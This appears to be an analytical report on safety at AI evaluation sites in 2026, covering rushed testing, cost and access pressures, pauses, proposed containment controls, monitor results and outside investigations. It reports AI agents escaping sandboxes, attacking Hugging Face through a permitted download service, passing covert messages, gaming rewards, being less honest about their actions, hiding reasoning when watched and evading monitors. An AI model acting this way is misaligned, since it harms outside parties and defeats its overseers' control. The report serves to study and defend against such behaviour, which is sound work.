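In July 2026, some testers were still complaining that they got far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios does not say how many testers complained or which developers they meant.

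These accounts are about the quality of the measurement, but a short window could also make the site less safe, because hours spent checking a sandbox produce no scores. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations. Lack of time is a poor explanation for its open connection, though, since checking whether a sandbox can reach the internet takes minutes. Time matters more for slower checks. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision, before the evaluation begins, and to confirm that every task can be solved. These checks would take up a good part of a two-day window.

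### What a hard test costs

As models improve, they solve the old tests, and the replacements need more computing power. Some also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the model evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days.

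Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and one as large as ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, would cost about $45 million to $90 million. The flaws would also not stay useful for long, because a responsible buyer would report them to the software's makers, who would fix them.

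One frontier developer dismissed this concern, telling Canal that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder" and discover new flaws by itself.

That would save the tester a great deal of money but put strangers at risk, since a model looking for flaws on the open internet may try them out on other people's systems. The evidence is slight, because Canal is the only source for the exchange, Axios does not name the developer, and nobody has shown that anyone ran the test this way. The exchange is still the most direct published example of cost pressure towards weaker containment.

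A cheaper and safer way to run such a test is to copy open-source software into a sealed sandbox and let the model search it for new flaws. But nobody knows in advance whether the copy contains a flaw the model could find, so a failure is hard to interpret. The task may also be impossible, and OpenAI's agents started looking for answers elsewhere when they faced an impossible task. Testers could plant their own flaws, but these might be easier to spot than natural ones.

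### Shared access

Outside testers usually work with a developer's model by sending requests to the developer's computers rather than running it on their own machines, and the developer limits how many requests they can send. According to Axios, testers often share one connection, so they soon reach the limit and can't complete large evaluations before the model's release.

Suppose a tester wants ten attempts at each of 12 cyber ranges, and each attempt takes 20 hours. That makes 2,400 hours. If the connection supports five attempts at a time, the job takes 20 days. A tester with five days can make only 30 attempts, or two or three at each range.

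A tester who runs only two attempts can easily miss a real ability. Kimi K3 finished the range "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, it has an 81% chance of failing two attempts in a row and a 35% chance of failing ten. A tester with time for only two attempts would probably have reported that the model could not finish the range.

The limit also gives testers a reason to skip safety checks if trial runs of the sandbox or the monitor count towards it along with the runs that produce scores. A developer could easily remove that reason by exempting safety checks from the limit.

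### Evaluators who need the developer's goodwill

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arise because developers let outsiders test their unreleased models voluntarily. As a result, he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side."

An evaluator in this position may hesitate to ask for another week, or to refuse to start until someone has verified the network. Even a developer that makes no threats could choose a less demanding evaluator next time. Chan no longer works at METR and can speak more freely than people who still need access, but Axios reports no case in which a developer punished an evaluator for being difficult.

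Some evaluators have been willing to embarrass the companies they depend on. METR had free use of OpenAI's models when it published its severe account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a similar case. Testers of OpenAI's Astra model found that it recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

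In that case, the testers spoke up despite their dependence, but they had no power to delay the release. Published criticism also can't show how much other evaluators left unsaid.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let some evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but says that neither company has fully kept it, because both have trade secrets to protect. Fuller access would help with usage limits but do less to reduce testers' dependence on the company's goodwill, since the company would still decide whom to let in.

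### Competition between developers

The release date usually sets the deadline for a test, and developers have strong financial reasons to keep to that date. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who was objecting to government limits on who could use new models. Ball argued that a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and that the developer earns back much of this in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall.

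If those months number four, each week of delay uses up about 6% of them. That is a large loss for a week of extra testing, but its size depends on what competitors do. A model loses its value when a rival releases something better, so a company that waits alone bears the full loss. If every developer waited the same week, none of them would lose much.

Company rules reflect these pressures. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety.

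Both changes matter to testers because someone who wants to postpone a risky evaluation has a stronger case if the company has promised in writing to wait. Neither change switched off a monitor or opened a network at a test site.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

In the autumn, several people who had worked on safety at the companies said the pace was too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and explained why in *The Atlantic*.

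Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, Robinson wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take enough care. Robinson also criticises OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports Robinson's view that this "guarantees periodic failures". Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe.

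Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson blaming "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. OpenAI's decision in early July to repair its download service and restart the tests fits that description, although the article does not indicate that Robinson had the decision in mind.

OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch problems earlier in training.

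Robinson's criticism carries weight because someone who oversees the safety report for a launch is well placed to see how the rush affects testing. But the essay offers an insider's explanation of incidents that OpenAI had already disclosed, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Heidecke, who had defended the balance between speed and care in 2025, had also left by then, but Mint does not report why.

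### A similar failure with nothing to sell

The wish for information can evidently lead testers to weaken containment even without commercial pressure. UK AISI is a government institute with no product, investors or release date, but in July it gave its agents open internet access to make a routine test more realistic, and it could have postponed that test. If commercial pressure were the main cause of unsafe tests, such an institute should have been much safer.

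A launch deadline, the simplest commercial explanation, does not account for OpenAI's tests either. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so OpenAI had no launch date to meet when it restarted the tests on 7 July.

Those who blame commercial pressure can argue that it acts less directly. Developers compete in research as well as in products, and OpenAI may have wanted the prototype's results for its next model. Competition also sets the pace for everyone who tests the models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. At that speed, a permission reviewed once a year becomes as outdated between reviews as one reviewed every two years used to. UK AISI failed to reconsider internet access in time partly because it did not keep up with companies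 that were racing each other.

This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can now explain a failure at any kind of site. A better test would compare how sites behave once something has gone wrong, when stopping is expensive for a company and fairly cheap for an institute. UK AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of its alarm. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping. The difference is in the expected direction, but OpenAI had far more agents running, and two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of money from that of size.

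Removing commercial pressure from a test site would not be enough. Non-profit and government testers, like companies, need someone to question their requests for realism.

### Pauses and what they cost

Both companies have also accepted delays for the sake of safety, which they would not have done if competition decided everything.

| When in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
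| From April | Anthropic | Work on most new product features | Until each team met set security goals; most had by early summer |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Both had resumed by 31 August |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some were still off on 31 August |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
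| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

The April effort is the most persuasive because it came before the July incidents and the bad publicity. Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Yet all this work missed the tests at Irregular, a contractor, which shows that a company can spend heavily on safety and still leave gaps in contracted work.

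OpenAI says its stricter standards caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but gives no figure. It also redirected staff to security and alignment. When it began moving paused work into its more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment research, so work to make models more capable was delayed more. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the pause covered only certain kinds of training.

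Internal tests also led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI still had a recent model to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. But thezvi judges that Anthropic was clearly ahead among the most capable models at the time, which gave OpenAI a competitive reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

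On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026) reports that more than 100 employees will move to safety work.

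The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and everyone else's research continue during the delay.

Repeated waits cause a longer delay in the same group's model. Anthropic has also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training, and Amodei wants a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for all developers. Gould and Bostock (2026) apply the group's model to these proposals in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the results, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The waits presumably add up because they apply to each new model. Gould and Bostock still consider the effect small, because researchers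 can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates measure how much a pause changes the date a dangerous ability arrives, which is the wrong measure for a test site. Six weeks is ample time to try every route out of a sandbox, connect a monitor and remove the impossible tasks. Even a pause that hardly changes the date could determine whether the site is ready, if staff use the time to prepare.

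Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has delayed training for safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay, of more than a month, to investors in its October filing when Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure. The article accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have considered the delay expensive. But the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

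### Testing during training

Several people have proposed starting tests much earlier to relieve the pressure on testers before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues in Axios that release is no longer the most important barrier, because a clever misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests. Amodei also wants companies to assess safety both during training and before release.

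The events of 2026 support testing models during training as well as before release. A rule that required tests only before release would never have applied to OpenAI's prototype, whose agents began leaving each other messages in training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Problems found early can also be quick to correct. In February Anthropic noticed a Claude model gaming its rewards during training and lost only three days of work correcting it. But OpenAI staff noticed the message board in May and the training went on, so an early test is of little use unless someone can act on the result.

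Testing during training would give evaluators months instead of days. It would not replace the final test, because the model keeps changing. In 2025, some of OpenAI's testers complained that they had to evaluate less advanced versions than the company released. Outside evaluators would also depend on the developer for longer and need access to models that it guards more closely.

Testing more often also increases the total risk. Suppose the chance of an out-of-scope action is 1 in 100,000 per run, and a full evaluation takes 10,000 runs. A single evaluation before release then has about a 10% chance of producing at least one such action. If the site runs the evaluation at ten points during training, the chance rises to about 63%. Early versions of the model may be less capable and so less dangerous, but a site that tests ten times as often needs to make each run about ten times safer to keep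 its total risk the same.

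## Controls proposed for the test site

In August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI each published changes meant to make test runs safer. Together they propose six main controls: no internet access unless someone justifies it, several independent barriers, a check of the isolation before testing, tasks that have a solution, a clear statement of scope, and a monitor that can intervene during a run. Most of these take work but don't affect the measurement, though removing internet access is the main exception.

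### No internet unless someone justifies it

When any outside organisation tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks it to run cyber tests without internet access by default. The test environment may connect only to the service the tester uses to reach the model. The tester keeps the access keys for that service outside the environment, so a model that takes over its test machine won't find them there.

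If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. UK AISI's July test would have failed this condition because nobody had built a monitor for it.

OpenAI restricts internet access according to the risk of the work. High-risk workloads may not have direct or indirect internet access, and can use only a service that supplies saved web content for specific purposes. Other research may fetch live pages through the same service, but only case by case. The ban on indirect access matters most, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet connection.

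Irregular argues that some scenarios still need controlled internet access. UK AISI's July test probably did not need it, since a local collection of tools could have met most of its agents' needs.

Exceptions can also become routine, which is often how safety procedures start to weaken. A site can guard against this by stating the task, destinations and model in each permission, and by ending the permission when a new model arrives.

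### Barriers that fail separately

A sandbox is software, so it can contain bugs, and models are getting better at finding them. In the newspaper commentary *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, Olson compares the model to a prisoner who specialises in picking locks. The usual remedy is to add a second barrier behind the first, but this helps much less if one fault can defeat both.

Let *p* be the chance that a barrier fails during a test. If two barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail is *p*². With *p* at 1%, that is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a share *β* of failures come from a common cause that defeats both barriers at once. The chance that both fail is then roughly:

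*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If *β* is 10%, the result is about 1 in 925, nearly eleven times worse. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness improves this only to about 1 in 1,000, far less than removing the common cause would.

OpenAI had a common cause of this kind in July. On the night of the 9th, its outbound network controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet, but the agent then got around them through the download service, which OpenAI had deliberately made available from inside the sandbox.

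OpenAI's plan requires high-risk code to run inside a virtual machine, with separate network limits on the sandbox and the wider computing cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, and is adding controls to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits. These measures should have little effect on scores, provided the agents can still get the software they need. The expense is mostly in engineering and equipment.

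### Checking the sandbox before the test

Anthropic requires its partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. One evaluation can include thousands of runs, so a careful site would have a program repeat the check at the start of each run, which takes moments. OpenAI warns that accidental gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It is therefore developing tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly and test whether the barriers still hold.

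A connection test can find a route that someone left open but not an unknown flaw, so Anthropic also asks partners to let the model under test look for one. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the test, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it.

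The blogger thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic for running tests with lowered safeguards without first having their models try their best to break out of the sandbox. Anthropic had already been using its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but the cyber tests that went wrong ran in Irregular's environment.

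A short rehearsal is weak evidence that a model won't escape during the real test. If a model fails to escape in 300 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of escaping is still about 1% per attempt, which would allow about 30 escapes in an evaluation of 3,000 runs. Anthropic recommends testing at length for this reason. Each attempt should also last as long as a real run, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. After the rehearsal, the site needs to rebuild the environment, or agents in the real test may find notes that earlier agents left behind.

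### Tasks that have a solution

Closing the network can make a task impossible by accident. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's training tasks asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. The agent reasoned for a long time and then tried to break into the download service. It failed but left a file there, and the agents' message board began in the same service four days later.

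A site that tightens its network has to check its tasks again under the new settings. Otherwise, it may give agents a reason to attack the new barrier.

Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable "in principle". UK AISI is adding checks that its tasks are "solvable by the intended route". This is a better standard, because a task that a model can solve only by cheating would pass Anthropic's check as worded. The most direct proof is running a reference solution in the same sandbox as the model, with the same network limits. The solution also has to keep working for the whole run. One practice target at Irregular shut down after 24 hours, which a check at the start would have missed.

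This check may force a site to drop its hardest tasks. Some of the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved probably have solutions that a better model could find. The check also can't remove all the pressure on an agent, because a task that is too hard for the agent looks much like an impossible one, so the agent still needs a working way to give up.

### Scope as an instruction

Blanchette explains in *Accidental breach* that human professionals begin a security test with authorisation and a defined scope, and that a company can authorise an attack on its own network but not on anyone else's. OpenAI therefore had no power to authorise a test of Hugging Face.

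Anthropic wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. It wants these limits written as instructions instead of claims about the environment. UK AISI's July prompt covered the targets but not the use of the open internet.

A written scope also gives the monitor limits to enforce. Without one, a monitor watching a cyber test can see that the model is attacking a computer but cannot tell whether that computer is an allowed target.

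Blanchette warns that an AI agent may treat a boundary as another obstacle. Anthropic's replays partly support this, since a reminder that usually stopped Mythos 5 immediately had much less effect three turns later. The scaffolding could easily repeat the scope throughout a run. A clear scope should hardly affect the score, although a cautious model might also avoid some permitted attacks.

### Monitors that can block an action

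Monitors differ in how early they intervene. The classifier Anthropic built for its own tests checks actions before they run and can block them. Anthropic asks somewhat less of its partners. Their monitors must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the exercise if the run violates its scope, so they may intervene only after the first violation has happened.

In September, Anthropic reported how several monitors would have handled the three incidents it had studied in depth:

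| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Automatic review from Claude Code | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged, because the model described the harm |
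| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | Flagged about 50% | Not reported | Would probably have missed it |

The classifiers' perfect record is less useful than it looks. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of the instructions, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic ran them on the models' actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many before the model reached the public internet, so they would have stopped permitted attacks too.

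The automatic reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, blocks risky actions, gives the reason and lets the model continue. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after being blocked and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone. The reviewer did badly on the research model, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise and the reviewer had instructions not to block those. A general exemption for such exercises is evidently too broad, so a monitor needs a list of the systems that the model may attack.

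The offline monitor, which reads transcripts after a run, did far better on Mythos 5 when it could not see the model's claims to be in a simulation. But seeing a model's reasoning can also help a monitor. In the research model's case, the offline monitor raised a flag only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it; the commands and their results would not have been enough. A site could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate whatever either one flags. This would catch more incidents but also produce more false alarms.

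The live blocking monitors have the best results, but Anthropic built them after the incidents and specifically to detect sandbox escapes. The company says they catch escapes "reliably" but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. OpenAI's evidence has a similar weakness because it tested runs it already knew to be dangerous. In these preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer from its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

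Blocking can also distort a score. Suppose a site makes 100 runs, the monitor ends 20 of them, and the model solves the task in 40 of the other 80. The success rate is 40% if the site counts the ended runs as failures and 50% if it leaves them out. Leaving them out may overstate the model's ability, because runs on the hardest tasks are the most likely to go out of scope. The site should report both figures and the number of runs the monitor ended.

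### The three packages compared

Anthropic wrote its requirements for outside partners but says it follows them internally too. OpenAI's plan covers its own research systems. UK AISI offers its three lessons to other evaluators, although they mainly concern its own tests.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default; exceptions need reliable detection and shutdown | None for high-risk work, apart from saved content; live pages case by case for other work | Staff must justify it each time; detailed limits on its use |
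| Barriers | Hardened sandbox with access keys kept outside | Virtual machines and two separate layers of network limits | A sandbox suited to each test |
| Checking isolation | Before every evaluation, including an escape attempt by the model | Regular automated attacks by OpenAI's own models | Not listed |
| Solvable tasks | Required | Not listed | Required, by the intended route |
| Scope in the prompt | Required, as an instruction | Not listed | Not listed, though the institute names its absence as a cause |
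| Monitoring | Ends the run and alerts a person | Alerts staff, who are expected to pause serious cases | Flags or blocks actions during the run |

Each organisation's strongest measures address its own failure. Anthropic relied on a connection nobody had checked, so it concentrates on checks before the test. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws, and most of its plan aims to limit the damage when a barrier fails. UK AISI had opened the network on purpose, and its plan starts with the decision to grant access.

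OpenAI's plan has no check for impossible tasks, although OpenAI itself identified them in its report as an important cause of the Hugging Face attack. UK AISI has no rule for testing a sandbox before use, but without a test, staff can't know whether the sandbox would contain a model that probes its boundaries.

Anthropic's proposed controls are the most complete for a single test, and a small contractor could follow most of them. OpenAI's are stronger against a very capable model but need far more engineering. The two sets complement each other because Anthropic's checks would show whether OpenAI's barriers work.

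All three packages depend heavily on the organisation that runs the site. Anthropic asks its partners to commit to the requirements, but has not said how it will confirm that a partner has done a check. A partner could send the result of its connection test with the scores, which would take almost no effort.

### Shared standards, published and promised

UK AISI has published the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, a free set of add-ons for its testing software, with advice on choosing a sandbox. The institute built it because existing products were too limited. For example, some could run a model's code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. The toolkit makes a good sandbox easier to build, but the site still has to configure the sandbox correctly.

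NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published in July by an international network of government AI institutes, leaves tests of AI agents outside its main scope. For questions such as sandbox configuration, it refers readers to other documents, including METR's example protocol for agent evaluations and NIST AI 800-2, from the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

Guidance on outside testers' access to models is also developing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. The workshops took place between October and December 2025, before the 2026 incidents at test sites. Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit co-founded by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, is developing standards for controlling AI, according to Transformer's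 *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

Other documents are only promised, or are not public. In August, Irregular said it would publish a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, including standards for internet access. OpenAI agreed to take part, but Irregular does not appear to have published the paper yet. OpenAI also announced a review of its outside testing, which will cover requests for internet access, the handling of passwords and keys, and the conditions for stopping a test. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to release it.

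A common standard would be especially useful to contractors. One contractor, Irregular, tests models for several developers. If each developer sets different rules, Irregular has to maintain several versions of the same environment, which gives it more settings to get wrong.

### The case for physically separate networks

Some experts want test sites to go further and use an air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network. Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, the computer scientist Gang Wang of the University of Illinois suggested cutting the internet connection entirely. In the same article, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University compares test environments to laboratories that contain dangerous viruses, but he still wants developers to test models with lowered safeguards so that people know what to expect.

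In October, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, made a similar demand in an open letter. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, counts 499 signatures. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's main request, that organisations "initially default to air gapping cyber-capable models". The letter also proposes an international body to develop safe ways of giving models more access, so the air gap need not be permanent.

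The argument for having no physical link to the internet is that a firewall blocks traffic only if its software works and someone has configured it correctly. Without a link, a forgotten setting or an unknown software flaw cannot connect the model to the internet.

News reports define "air gap" differently. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes a physical disconnection, while dpa-AFX also counts "logical" isolation, which software can provide. A site using the looser definition could easily mistake a sandbox like OpenAI's for an air gap.

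Outside testers face the biggest practical difficulty because the most advanced models run on the developer's own computers and testers reach them over a network. To close that connection, the developer would have to bring the testers into its buildings or give them a copy of the model, which someone might steal. Anthropic's rule is a compromise that cuts off the practice machines from everything except the model. The site must make sure that the remaining link carries only the model's commands and their results.

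An air gap also protects only systems outside the disconnected network. OpenAI's agents took over a cluster that the company used for research, and they could have done the same on a disconnected network that contained both the test and other work, so the test needs its own equipment. Staff also have to carry in every tool and update by hand, and an air-gapped site can't measure live web search.

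The letter calls for air gaps when these models are developed and deployed, as well as when they are tested. A programming assistant that could not connect to anything would lose most of its usefulness to customers. That is a strong objection to air gaps for released products, but it hardly applies to a capture-the-flag exercise, because all the targets are inside the sandbox.

Dan Lahav, who heads Irregular, told the news agency AFP that containment is "a very hard research challenge". The article appeared on 24 July, three days before Anthropic told Irregular about the open connection in its own tests. Lahav is probably right about containing a model that can find unknown flaws. But *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter attributes some of the incidents to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which better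 describes the fault at Irregular.

### Which control would have prevented which incident

The table estimates whether each control, added alone, would have prevented the harm to outsiders in the three main groups of incidents.

| Control | Irregular | UK AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | Probably | Yes | No |
| Independent barriers | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
| Isolation check before the test | Yes | No | Doubtful |
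| Tasks that have a solution | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Scope as an instruction | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Live monitor that blocks actions | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Physically separate network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A default of no internet access would have helped at Irregular only if the network had enforced it. A written policy would have changed nothing, because both companies believed the tests were offline. OpenAI's agents already had no direct internet access.

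Extra barriers might not have protected the people UK AISI's agents approached, because staff who wanted the agents to have internet access would have opened those barriers too. A barrier that allowed downloads but blocked messages and uploads would have protected them much better.

A simple connection test at OpenAI would probably have passed, because the first attempts to get out through the rebuilt download service failed. A long escape rehearsal would have had a better chance of exposing the flaw, which agents in the real test found within hours. But the real test involved tens of thousands of agents, and a smaller rehearsal might not have exposed the flaw.

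Solvable tasks would have removed one motive in all three groups. At Irregular, solvable tasks might have kept the research model on its assigned target. But the early Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target during the run, and no earlier check could have prevented that. Some agents at UK AISI left their scope even though they had the instructions they needed, and some at OpenAI joined the attack even though they already had the correct flag.

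A scope instruction would probably have stopped Claude Opus 4.7, which gave up in replays when it learned that it had no permission. It is doubtful that one would have stopped Mythos 5 at either Irregular or UK AISI. OpenAI's agents already knew they were breaking their instructions, so another instruction may not have stopped them. The company's production harness and prompt might have restrained more of them. But even the hundredfold reduction seen in its preliminary tests would have left about seven of the roughly 700 attackers, and those seven could still have shared stolen passwords with each other.

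The monitors have a "probably" in every column, but the prediction is least certain for UK AISI. Its agents had permission to use the internet, so a monitor could not have treated every outside connection as a violation. The monitor would have had to recognise a fake identity or a malicious contribution despite output from Mythos 5 asserting that the people involved were part of a simulation. Anthropic's September tests did not include that incident.

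## Disclosure, outside investigation and law

Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI each decided what to publish about their own failures. Staff at other sites can learn from these accounts but have to trust that nothing important is missing.

### What each kind of inquiry can establish

A developer that discloses an incident has the best records and can publish quickly, but its first explanation may be wrong. Anthropic admits that it did less analysis for its July account because it wanted to disclose promptly. In that account, it blamed operations more than the models. The developer also decides which events to report, so a lack of reports is very weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

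Reviewers invited by a developer can compare its account with the transcripts, question staff and judge what it has left out. METR (2025), for example, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models and found the cuts in the public version justified on balance. But invited reviewers see only what the developer agrees to show them, so they can't establish that nothing else happened.

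A regulator or court can demand documents and testimony that a company would rather keep private, including some about events the company never mentioned. But it may work slowly, lack technical staff and keep much of what it learns confidential.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR to study how its agents had behaved. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free.

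OpenAI set the period for the inquiry at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later. The two organisations agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover the earlier trouble in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how well the safeguards worked or the repairs OpenAI planned. METR could therefore describe the agents' reasoning in detail but could not examine why staff had let the tests continue.

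METR also couldn't run the research prototype behind about 95% of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. Locking away a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of replay experiment that led Anthropic to change its explanation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. METR kept the right to describe the terms of the inquiry and to warn readers if important information was missing. It judged that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

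In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports two main criticisms of the inquiry. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that METR's access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion, which gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Krueger wants dozens of investigators who have no such relationship and can take as long as they need.

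METR concedes that its investigators knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their choices about drafting, editing and redactions. The investigators stand by their conclusions.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, defines an independent outsider as a person or organisation that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and whose conclusions the developer does not control. By that definition, METR's inquiry was at best partly independent. METR reached its own conclusions, but it relied on OpenAI for evidence, computing power and permission to publish non-public facts.

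OpenAI originally reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR's investigation was worth doing because it found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, which matters to anyone designing a test.

METR also obtained better evidence by asking for it. On its first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted that this left gaps, and OpenAI then supplied a broader set of 1,196. METR's 91-page final report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

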